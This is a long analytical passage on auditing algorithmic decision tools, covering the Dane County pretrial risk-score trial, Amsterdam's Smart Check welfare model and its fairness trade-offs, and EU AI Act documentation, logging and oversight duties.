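The figure of 55 offences is invented, though the disagreement counts are real. The study's bounds are narrower because they also use the cases where the judge was given the score. In those cases, the judge released more of the people whom the algorithm would have released, leaving only 70 with unknown outcomes.

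### Results over a range of weights

Showing the judge the score made no statistically significant difference to releases followed by a new offence (ℓ = 0), to needless cash bails (very large ℓ), or to the total of the two (ℓ = 1). The comparison is therefore inconclusive in all three cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the algorithm alone with the judge alone at values of ℓ from 0.01 to 100, much as decision curve analysis reports results over a range of thresholds. With new criminal activity as the outcome, the data favour the judge when ℓ is at least 1.78 and are inconclusive below that. For white arrestees and for women, the comparison is inconclusive at every value tested.

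This result is narrower than the study's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, replacing the judge with an algorithm "yields worse classification performance", but for this outcome the overall comparison is inconclusive even at equal weights. The data also don't show whether the judge or the algorithm does better if a new offence is considered worse than needless bail, as many people would consider it. The evidence is firmer that the algorithm would impose more needless cash bail. In the preprint of the same title, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also report that the algorithm alone had a significantly higher error rate for missed court dates and for new violence, which supports the judge at equal weights.

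No weight favours the algorithm, partly because of what the trial could detect. Data from the group without the score could, on their own, favour the algorithm only if more than 89 (46%) of the 195 people it would have treated more harshly had offended. Across all cases in the study, 25% had a new offence on record.

The result depends on Dane County's cut-offs as well as on the PSA. A matrix that recommended cash bail for 25% of people instead of 36% might do better, and researchers could test it on the same data. They can use the framework to evaluate any algorithm whose recommendation they can calculate for each case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model. Its recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions in every subgroup, though Llama 3 is now an old model and did not have the lawyers' arguments from the hearing.

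The complete trial also found no benefit from the advice. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% without it. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. But 28% of all cases with the printout had new criminal activity, compared with 27% without it, and no other main outcome changed significantly. The county employed two full-time assessors to produce the scores, so an audit that includes staff time would record the advice as a cost with no measured benefit.

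The main commissioner had expected otherwise, telling the researchers before the results were known that the system improved his decisions and that he would be "astonished" if it had no effect. His confidence is another reason not to treat users' trust as evidence of better decisions. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* still describes the PSA as a tool the county uses.

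### When to show the advice and when to follow it

The advice might help in some cases even if it makes no difference on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore looked for two rules, one for when the judge should see the recommendation and one for when the judge should follow it. They considered only simple rules based on the three PSA outputs, in which the answer can't switch back and forth as risk rises.

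For the first rule, they used the subtraction described above to estimate how showing the advice changed the weighted loss for each combination of scores. The rule shows the advice where doing so lowers the loss. For the second rule, they had only bounds, so it follows the algorithm where the algorithm would do better than the judge even in the worst case. If a court adopted this second rule, it would be a deferral policy. Its worst-case test requires stronger evidence for following the algorithm than for following the judge, which is itself a value judgment.

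Both rules selected only people with a violence flag and relatively high scores for missing court and for new crime. About 300 of the 1,891 cases had the flag. At equal weights, showing the advice under the first rule would prevent about 10 errors per 1,000 cases, compared with never showing it. Following the algorithm under the second rule would prevent at least four per 1,000 by the study's worst-case estimate. Because these gains are small, an auditor should test both rules on the trial's later cases, which were not used to choose them. The main commissioner also paid little attention to the violence flag because he doubted that it separated people well.

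### Objections to the trial and the framework

A study of one county, and largely one commissioner, can't show how the PSA affects judges elsewhere. Dane County provided a prosecutor and a public defender at every hearing, and the commissioner could look up criminal histories himself, so the printout may have added little to what he knew. He also said he had become better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the effect. Limiting the study to first arrests reduces one form of this problem, where a judge remembers a person's score from an earlier hearing. Only trials in other courts can test whether the results hold elsewhere, and the Access to Justice Lab has been running some.

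The advice could also have affected behaviour without changing the bail decision. The commissioner usually mentioned the scores when announcing the decision, so defendants knew how the system had rated them. When he referred someone for supervision, staff normally used the matrix's supervision level if the case had a printout and their own judgment if it did not. This conflicts with the assumption that makes N cancel. The error may be small for new crime, since the studies that APPR cites generally did not find that supervision reduces arrests, but an auditor should check whether supervision differed between the groups.

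Recorded offences are a proxy for what people did. The trial counted a new arrest or citation if it led to a charge that could carry jail time, but some of those people may have been innocent, and other offences never came to light. The interim data also lacked all records from other states, and arrests in other Wisconsin counties that never led to charges. Random assignment means that these gaps should affect both groups equally, so they are unlikely to create a false difference between judges with and without the score. They are a bigger problem when evaluating the algorithm alone. If the records miss offences by people whom the judge released and the algorithm would not have, the algorithm will look harsher than it is.

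New crime may also be the wrong outcome for judging these bail decisions. At the time of the trial, Wisconsin law let courts set cash bail only at the amount needed to make someone return to court, and the commissioner focused on that risk. The preprint's result for missed court dates is therefore closer to the legal question he faced, and is less favourable to the algorithm than the main result.

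The most serious objection is that a single ratio can't express the value of liberty. The framework treats $100 bail that someone pays the same day as the same harm as bail that keeps someone in jail for months. It also counts cash bail as harmless whenever the person would have offended. Reporting results for a range of ℓ lets readers choose the ratio, but every result still depends on these assumptions. The trial partly makes up for this by separately reporting days in jail, which also did not change significantly.

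The framework also treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if bail would not stop them. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that accounting for behaviour under both decisions generally requires stronger assumptions. The limit matters in Dane County, where Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not with cash bail. If about 25% of arrested people would commit a new offence on a signature bond, cash bail would prevent the offence for at most about one in five of those people.

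This changes which ℓ a person should use. Someone who thinks an offence is five times as bad as a needless bail would ordinarily set ℓ at 0.2. But if bail prevents only a fifth of the offences, failing to impose it on a likely offender does only a fifth of the harm, so ℓ should be 1. On this rough estimate, the data favour the judge over the algorithm for anyone who thinks an offence is up to about 2.8 times as bad as a needless bail. Without the adjustment, that limit is only a little over 0.5 times.

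## Amsterdam's check of welfare applications

Amsterdam also gave officials a risk score, in this case for new social assistance applications. The city's system, Smart Check, marked some applications as worth investigating. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a marked application went to an enforcement employee, who first checked whether it needed investigation. The rest went to income-support staff, who could still refer an application to enforcement. Smart Check determined which applicants came under closer scrutiny, but it was not a full deferral policy because people made every final decision, as in Dane County.

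That scrutiny is itself a burden, because investigators can request bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit them at home, and the process can delay payments. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), jointly reported by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, cites city figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

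### How Smart Check scored an application

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution from each data point and adds them up. It used 15 data points, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The threshold for a flag was a score of 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

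The addition lets staff see how much each data point raised or lowered a score. But Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) point out in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that complex statistics still determine each contribution, so the model remains partly a black box. They credit Amsterdam with explaining its choice of variables and model type, but they found no explanation of why it needed machine learning or why it had not considered simpler written rules. With only 15 data points, a short list of rules would have been an obvious comparison policy.

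### What counted as a correct flag

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations to predict whether city staff would judge a case "investigation worthy", a label that is broader than fraud and could include honest mistakes. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to repeat them. The training data also had a selective labels problem, because they covered only cases that caseworkers had chosen to investigate.

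In the live pilot, employees judged each flag with a checklist of six questions. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, reports that one question was whether Smart Check's three most important data points clearly indicated a problem. The city meant the checklist to prevent confirmation bias, but it directed employees to the model's reasons before they decided whether the model was right. As in Utah, their agreement with the model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement in a blind review would have been.

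### Choosing a definition of fairness

Amsterdam wanted the model to treat demographic groups equally, which required choosing what to equalise. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the city's first model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flags, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of the group's flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
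| False positive share | Wrong flags, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly between groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because an auditor needs only the flagged cases and the size of each group. To calculate the false positive rate, the auditor would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order, and nobody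 routinely investigates unflagged applications.

But even when two groups have the same false positive share, innocent people in one group can face a higher risk of being flagged. The figures in the table imply that about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases were investigation worthy. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the same as for Dutch applicants, a non-Dutch person who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch person. Someone who thinks fairness is owed to individuals might prefer to equalise that chance.

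Doing so would create a different gap. Suppose the model flagged 25.9% of the applications that didn't need investigation and 44.4% of those that did, in both groups. About 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, compared with 28% of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, so a flag would be weaker evidence against a Dutch applicant.

Reducing one kind of bias doesn't have to increase another when the true rates differ between groups, though Lighthouse Reports concludes that it must. A perfect model would eliminate both error gaps and shrink the gap in flagging from 18 points to 13. An imperfect model can't satisfy every definition at once, but a more accurate one can do better on several. The true rates may also differ by less than 47% and 60% suggest, since those figures came from the judgments of city staff. If staff were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the error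 would affect three of the four measures. Statistical parity would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on whether a flag was right.

### Wrongful investigations and missed errors

A fairness definition determines how to share out wrongful investigations, but not how many to accept for each error found. Deciding how many requires a value weight, and the published accounts don't contain one. The city said that investigations are unpleasant for people who have done nothing wrong, but that an undetected error can also hurt the applicant, who may later have to repay the money and fall into debt.

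The threshold doesn't reveal the weight either. If Smart Check's scores were calibrated, a threshold of 0.56 would imply w = 0.79, so a missed error would be slightly less bad than a wrongful investigation. But more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. If the true rates were 50% in training and 7% in live use, and applications of each kind otherwise looked the same in both, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%. That implies w ≈ 10, so a missed error would be about ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation. The same threshold could therefore imply either judgment about harm, and the city apparently approved neither.

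### The Participation Council says stop

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to end the experiment. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of risk, and it objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate.

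On that last point, the council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications in the later pilot would have been fraudulent, so at least 361 of the 408 that Smart Check flagged (88%) would not have been. The city could reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, but someone who accepts an intrusive search for fraud may not accept the same search for mistakes such as a missing form.

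The city removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables, reduced the total number of variables, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It rejected the main advice and went ahead with the pilot. The council had stopped taking part after six months.

Amsterdam never ran a formal elicitation like the one for donor lungs, and such a survey would not have captured the council's objection. Asking how many wrongful investigations are worth one detected error only makes sense if the city will run the system. People who think the city has no right to profile applicants can't express that view by choosing a high or low w. If an auditor recorded only the variables that the city dropped, the consultation would look like a success. The record should also include the question the council answered, its advice to stop, and who overruled that advice and why.

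openresearch.amsterdam says that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in development. It did change the model, but the council had no power to stop the project. The elected city council had little influence at this stage either. Its members learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city had planned to begin it, and Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that the city was informing them and not asking them to vote.

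Applicants could also refuse to let Smart Check process their data, and nobody did. This is weak evidence that they consented, because people who need money from the city may worry that refusing will make them look suspicious. The council's opposition was not unusual. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly raised benefit recipients' trust in AI and didn't change their basic rejection of it.

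### The offline tests

Amsterdam first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which gave it a proper baseline to compare the model against.

| Test | Groups with more wrongful flags |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
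| First model, offline | Men (14% more), non-Dutch nationals (30% more), people with non-Western nationality (almost twice as many) |
| Corrected model, offline | Nearly equal for Western and non-Western nationality |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Women (22% more) and Dutch nationals |

The first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The city reweighted the training data to correct this bias. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationality and more to people with Western nationality. It did the opposite among the other cases.

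Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western cases are investigation worthy. If each of those non-Western cases counts as 0.875 of a case and each of those Western cases counts as about 1.17, both totals become 52.5. The other cases are adjusted in the opposite direction, so each group still adds up to 100. This makes the model less likely to associate risk with data points that are more common among non-Western applicants.

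After the correction, wrongful flags were almost equal by nationality, and accuracy in internal tests was 20% higher than that of caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew. Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents already had more wrongful flags than people without children, and that this gap widened after the correction. The city later said it had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis.

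These results were weaker evidence than they appeared. The city chose the correction after seeing the bias on its test applications, so later results on those applications were not fully out-of-sample. The corrected model would also flag some applications that the first model had not, and unless staff had reinvestigated those as well, nobody knew whether the new flags were right.

### The live pilot

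According to the Algorithm Register, the pilot ran from April to July 2023, though other accounts say it ended in August and Lighthouse Reports says it started in June. Flags now affected real applicants. Smart Check flagged 408 of 1,582 applications, or 26%.

Accounts of its performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and that the chance of finding a case worth investigating barely changed. Çapkurt, citing a letter from the alderman responsible, says the model selected cases more effectively than the manual process. The city's research platform also reports that false positives fell. Part of the disagreement may come from what each source counted, since enforcement staff screened the flags before any full investigation began. Separate counts of flags, cases that passed screening and errors that investigators confirmed would help settle it.

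The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the manual process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers relies on their results from an earlier period, when the applications may have been different.

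The difference in base rates between the training data and live applications probably explains much of the excess flagging. Lighthouse Reports says the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer applications, but results at one threshold can't show how many real errors the model would then have missed.

The reversal in bias is harder to explain. Smart Check did not use applicants' nationality, so the correction could work only through data associated with it, such as addresses or earlier benefits. If those associations were different among the 2023 applicants, the same correction could have been too strong. The city had not tried to correct for gender, so the reversal between men and women needs another explanation.

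The 22% gap may be due to chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, the gap's 95% confidence interval would run from 6% fewer wrongful flags for women to 58% more. The pilot would then be compatible with no gender bias, but also with a large bias against women. This fits the city's description of its bias analysis as inconclusive better than it fits the claim that the bias had reversed.

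The live results were therefore not precise enough to establish a new bias. But after them the city no longer had grounds to believe that the correction had worked, and it needed to know whether it had before using the model on every applicant. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff, as the city claimed before the pilot.

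### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, recommended ending the project. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced that he was stopping the pilot. On 17 April 2024, the city council agreed.

The official reason was that the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt is vice-chair of the city's personal data commission, one of the bodies that had approved the project. She objects that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty, and thinks the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise it.

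She is right that no test could have met the stated standard. Amsterdam could have set a maximum acceptable gap before the pilot, as the Swedish breast screening trial did for interval cancers. On the same assumptions as before, ruling out a 20% excess of wrongful flags for women would take about 3,200 applications, twice as many as the pilot had, if the pilot found no difference between the sexes. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which might have been enough for that one comparison. But it would have exposed more applicants to investigation prompted by a model the city already doubted.

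### What outsiders could check

Lighthouse Reports asked for Smart Check's records in January 2023, and the city complied immediately. It released documents, code and several versions of the model, so the journalists could invent an applicant and see how the score changed. Lighthouse shared the material with MIT Technology Review and Trouw.

European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, returning only totals. For each group, the totals showed how many applications were correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly left unflagged and wrongly left unflagged. Applicants were grouped in eight ways, including by gender, citizenship and parenthood. The totals covered the training and test data, the offline trial and the pilot, before and after reweighting.

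The journalists used these totals to confirm the first model's bias and the effect of the correction, and to find the problem with parenthood. They also published their code and the totals, so readers can apply other definitions of fairness. Outsiders usually get far less information. In an earlier investigation, Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

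They still had to trust the city's numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data. The city's new results for the corrected model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall conclusions were the same. If the city had stored the split and a fixed copy of each dataset, an auditor could have traced the differences.

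De Zwart objected that a model may look fair to migrants and to women but still be unfair to migrant women, and totals for one characteristic at a time also can't show whether this happened. The city could have also compared combined groups, though in a pilot of 1,582 people some of them would have been very small. An independent auditor with secure access to the records could have checked the city's totals without publishing anyone's data.

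### Did the process work?

De Koning thought the city had taken a scientific approach because it set out to see *whether* Smart Check would work. On this view the process succeeded, because the city measured bias, tried to fix it, ran a limited pilot and stopped before using the system more widely. The decision to stop is good evidence that the tests could change the outcome, which many audits never show. The process cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

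It doesn't address most of the critics' objections, which didn't depend on the pilot's results. De Zwart argued that the city had used every tool of "responsible AI" on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea", and that it had not shown enough need for the system to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The Participation Council objected to the use of personal data, and that objection would have applied even if the pilot had been perfectly accurate and unbiased. IJmker thought that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified, and that the money might have paid for more personal contact with residents.

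Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, made the best argument against treating stopping Smart Check as a safe choice. The city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council who objected to Smart Check, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always said so.

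De Zwart asked why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but haven't applied. The council's concern about personal data would remain. But a wrong flag might mean only an unnecessary letter, so the city could accept many more wrong flags for each person it helped.

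## What the EU AI Act requires to be recorded

The European Union's AI Act will require some records by law for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. By contrast, Amsterdam gave journalists Smart Check's records voluntarily, and Utah receives reports from Doctronic under a contract. The Act doesn't mention deferral policies or value weights, so an auditor would have to rely on its general requirements for documentation, logs and human oversight. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, before those requirements took effect. The law firm Osborne Clarke's unofficial consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), marks the changes.

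The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A city that builds and uses its own software is both provider and deployer.

### Two hypothetical systems

Suppose a company sells a city a tool for welfare applications. The tool estimates the probability that an application contains an error, approves the application if that probability is below a threshold, and otherwise passes it to a caseworker. The tool is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Some systems on the list can be exempt, for example if they only do preparatory work, but Article 6(3) excludes any system that profiles people from this exemption. A tool that scores applicants on their finances and history almost certainly profiles them.

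Another company sells a breast-screening tool that clears low-risk scans without a radiologist and passes the rest to radiologists. The tool is high-risk under Article 6(1) because it is a medical device that needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU rules. Breast screening is not listed in Annex III.

Several duties apply only to Annex III systems, such as the city's welfare tool. The city must assess the tool's impact on fundamental rights, tell applicants that it is using the tool, explain certain decisions to them and register its use in an EU database. The screening programme has none of these duties under the Act. A notified body must examine the screening tool, while the welfare tool's provider checks its own compliance (Article 43).

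### What the provider must document

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system and to keep it up to date. Annex IV sets out the contents, which under point 2(b) include the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system "is designed to optimise for", and any trade-offs made to meet the Act's technical requirements. Article 10 covers assumptions about what the data measure, which should include the use of a proxy outcome such as Amsterdam's "investigation worthy" label.

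The Act sets fairly demanding requirements for evidence about the AI itself. Providers must set their metrics and pass marks before testing (Article 9(8)), and Annex IV requires dated, signed test reports. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation, so the documentation should contain some evidence of out-of-sample performance.

The Act is less demanding about values. Suppose the screening company writes that it chose the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, which appears to answer what the system optimises for. If 7 in 1,000 women have cancer, this criterion treats one missed cancer as equal to about 142 needless recalls, but the company could meet the wording of Annex IV without calculating or defending that weight. The clause on trade-offs may not help, because the company could read it as covering technical compromises, such as accuracy against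 robustness, and not the balance between missed cancers and needless recalls.

The provider must also judge that the remaining risks are acceptable (Article 9(5)). The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so the provider has to give some thought to how bad each error is. However, a risk file that labels a missed cancer "critical" and a needless recall "minor" shows only which error is worse, which is consistent with any w above 1.

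Annex IV also binds only the provider. If the software scores each scan from 1 to 10 and the screening programme decides which scores need a radiologist, the Act does not clearly require the programme to record why it chose that threshold.

### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. These logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For the two tools here, a provider could reasonably conclude that it must log each score, threshold and route, but the Act doesn't mention these items.

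Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). Six months is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not come to light for two years. If a screening programme deleted its logs after six months, an auditor couldn't tell which of the missed cancers were on scans the AI had cleared alone. The programme should keep its logs longer, and the requirement that the period suit the system's purpose supports a good legal argument that it must. The provider has to keep its technical documentation for ten years, so an auditor who arrives after the logs are deleted may find that documentation but no record of individual cases.

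Threshold changes can also receive little scrutiny. Suppose the provider's original assessment covers thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30. If the scores are calibrated and the threshold follows the usual formula, the implied value weight is 19 at a threshold of 0.05 and 2.3 at 0.30. A hospital could move between these thresholds without a new assessment, because the Act does not count a change as a substantial modification if the provider planned for it in the original assessment.

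### Oversight, impact assessment and explanation

Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't expressly require a person to review every case, so it seems to allow an AI to clear scans alone, but overseers can't override a clearance they never see. The programme could have radiologists check a sample of cleared scans, though Article 14 sets neither a sample size nor a pass mark. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose competent, trained overseers, but it doesn't require them to measure how often those people are right on the cases the AI defers.

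Article 27 requires the city to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the welfare tool. The assessment must describe how the city will use the tool, which groups the tool may affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the human oversight, and what the city will do if harm occurs. It could list both wrongful payment and delayed payment as harms without comparing them. The city doesn't have to consult the people affected.

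Article 86 lets people ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when the decision relies on the output of an Annex III system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right is poorly suited to the welfare tool because the AI only approves applications. Every refusal comes from a caseworker, and the city might argue that the caseworker decided without relying on the AI. An applicant who waited three months because the tool sent the case to a caseworker might learn little about why the tool did so. A woman whose cancer the screening tool missed has no right to an explanation under Article 86, though data protection law may give her one.

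### Six records an auditor would want

In this table, "explicit" means a provision plainly covers the record, "arguable" means a provision's general wording could cover it, and "absent" means no duty in the Act covers it. For records marked "absent", the table cites the nearest provision.

| Record | Welfare tool | Breast-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Whose values were elicited | Absent: Article 27(1)(c) covers who is affected, not their views | Absent: Annex IV(2)(b) covers assumptions about patients, not their views |
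| Value weight | Arguable: Annex IV(2)(b) | Arguable: Annex IV(2)(b) |
| Reason for the threshold | Arguable if the provider sets it: Annex IV(2)(b). Absent if the city does: Article 27(1)(a) covers only the process | Arguable if the provider sets it: Annex IV(2)(b). Absent if the programme does: Article 26 covers use and monitoring |
| Later threshold changes | Explicit if the provider makes them: Annex IV(6). Arguable if the city does: Articles 12(2)(a) and 27(2) | Explicit if the provider makes them: Annex IV(6). Arguable if the programme does: Article 12(2)(a) |
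| Routing of each case | Arguable: Articles 12(2), 19 and 26(6) | Arguable: Articles 12(2), 19 and 26(6) |
| Evidence that people with AI do better than people alone | Absent: Article 15(3) covers the AI's accuracy | Absent: Article 15(3) covers the AI's accuracy |

Annex IV(6) covers "relevant changes" made by the provider. It doesn't mention thresholds, but a change that sends cases to a different decision-maker is surely relevant. For the last row, the Act doesn't require a comparison with radiologists working without AI, although someone could argue that a screening tool performs well only if the whole pathway does. Medical device law separately requires a clinical evaluation, which may provide some of the evidence for such a comparison.

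The requirements in the screening column could become weaker. Under the amended Article 2(13), the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit for products covered by other laws that protect people equally well. It could limit the provider's duties on documentation, logging and oversight design, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

### Who can see the records

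| Record | Who holds it | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Authorities on request, and the notified body for the screening tool |
| Instructions for use | Provider and deployer | Authorities, the notified body for the screening tool, and the public for the welfare tool |
| Logs | Whoever controls them | Authorities on request |
| Impact assessment | City | The market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, receives the results. The public sees a summary |
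| Explanation of a decision | City | The affected applicant, on request |

Neither deployer has a general right to the technical documentation. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the oversight it needs, but they need not explain why the provider chose a threshold. A hospital that wants the reason would have to ask for it in the contract.

The notified body has the strongest powers of any outside checker before a product goes on sale. Where necessary, it can examine the training and test data, demand or run more tests and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. But its job is to check the tool against the Act's requirements, which don't include justifying the value weight. It must also keep what it learns confidential.

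Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain records through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it (Article 77). A journalist would have access to much less. For the welfare tool, the EU database would contain the instructions, a basic description of the inputs and logic, and a summary of the impact assessment. The Act does not require such an entry for the screening tool.

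### Why a complete log may not explain the threshold

Suppose the welfare tool logs everything an auditor could ask for about each case. One entry gives a score of 0.08, a threshold of 0.10, the model version, the time and the result, which was automatic approval. The implied weight is 9. The city could have arrived at 0.10 in several ways:

- The elected council consulted residents and decided that a missed error was nine times as bad as a needless review.
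- The city had enough caseworkers for a fifth of applications, and a fifth happened to score above 0.10.
- The vendor set 0.10 as the default, and nobody at the city changed it.

All three would produce the same log for every applicant but justify different responses to a complaint. Residents who disagree with the council's judgment can try to change it, but if the threshold came from a staff shortage, the remedy may be to hire caseworkers. If doubtful applications then increased and the city moved the threshold to 0.15 to keep the workload steady, the implied weight would fall to 5.7 without anyone changing their mind about the harm.

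The city also cannot tell from the log whether the policy is better than caseworkers alone. To find out, it would need caseworkers to review a sample of the applications the AI approved, without knowing the AI's decision.

### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. As of October 2026, the Act doesn't yet require either tool to have the documentation, logs, oversight or impact assessment described here.

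Article 86 was not postponed and still applies from 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until the later dates, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

If a tool is already in use when its duties begin, they apply only once its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that started using the welfare tool in November 2027 and left its design alone would have nearly three years without these duties. The amendment doesn't specify whether a new threshold counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, the city could change how it weighs errors several times before the duties apply.

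### Will technical standards fill the gaps?

Much of the detail should come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers (Article 40).

These standards are late. The European Union cited this delay and delays in setting up national authorities among its reasons for postponing the dates. The amending regulation discusses standards for high-risk systems as a whole and doesn't report progress or give a delivery date specifically for those on logging and human oversight. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards aren't ready. The Commission can write its own specifications if standards are late or don't adequately protect fundamental rights (Article 41), and it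 must issue guidelines on the main duties.

There is a good case for leaving the details to standards. The Act covers systems as different as welfare tools and medical devices, and a compulsory value weight would not suit them all. The objections to numerical weights in the lung and Amsterdam cases support this view. Standards can also be more specific than legislation. For example, a logging standard could require systems to record the score, the threshold, its version and the route for every case, which would change "arguable" in the table to something close to "explicit".

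A standard can only help a provider meet requirements that the Act already contains. The Act doesn't require anyone to elicit values or to compare people using AI with people working alone. A standard might recommend both, but a provider that did neither would not break the law. The presumption in Article 40(1) also doesn't cover deployers' duties, although the deployer often sets the threshold and organises the human review.

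Richter, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Centric AI*, argue that good model performance, formal compliance and nominal human oversight are not enough to make a decision legitimate. They want organisations to state their non-negotiable values for each use, identify likely trade-offs early and name who has the authority to settle them. They also warn that professionals who rely on AI may lose the judgment they need to challenge it. If so, a team that did well at launch could get worse while the AI's accuracy stayed the same, and the accuracy figures the Act requires would not show the decline. Their article is an editorial and doesn't test whether recording values, trade-offs and authority improves decisions. The German screening study gives some support to the concern about teams, because detection was lower in scans tagged as normal.

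Richter and colleagues also point to an existing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000:2022, for tracing ethical values from early concepts into design decisions. It shows that a standard can cover values, at least by setting out a process for handling them. Following it would not create a presumption of compliance with the Act unless the EU chose to recognise it for that purpose.

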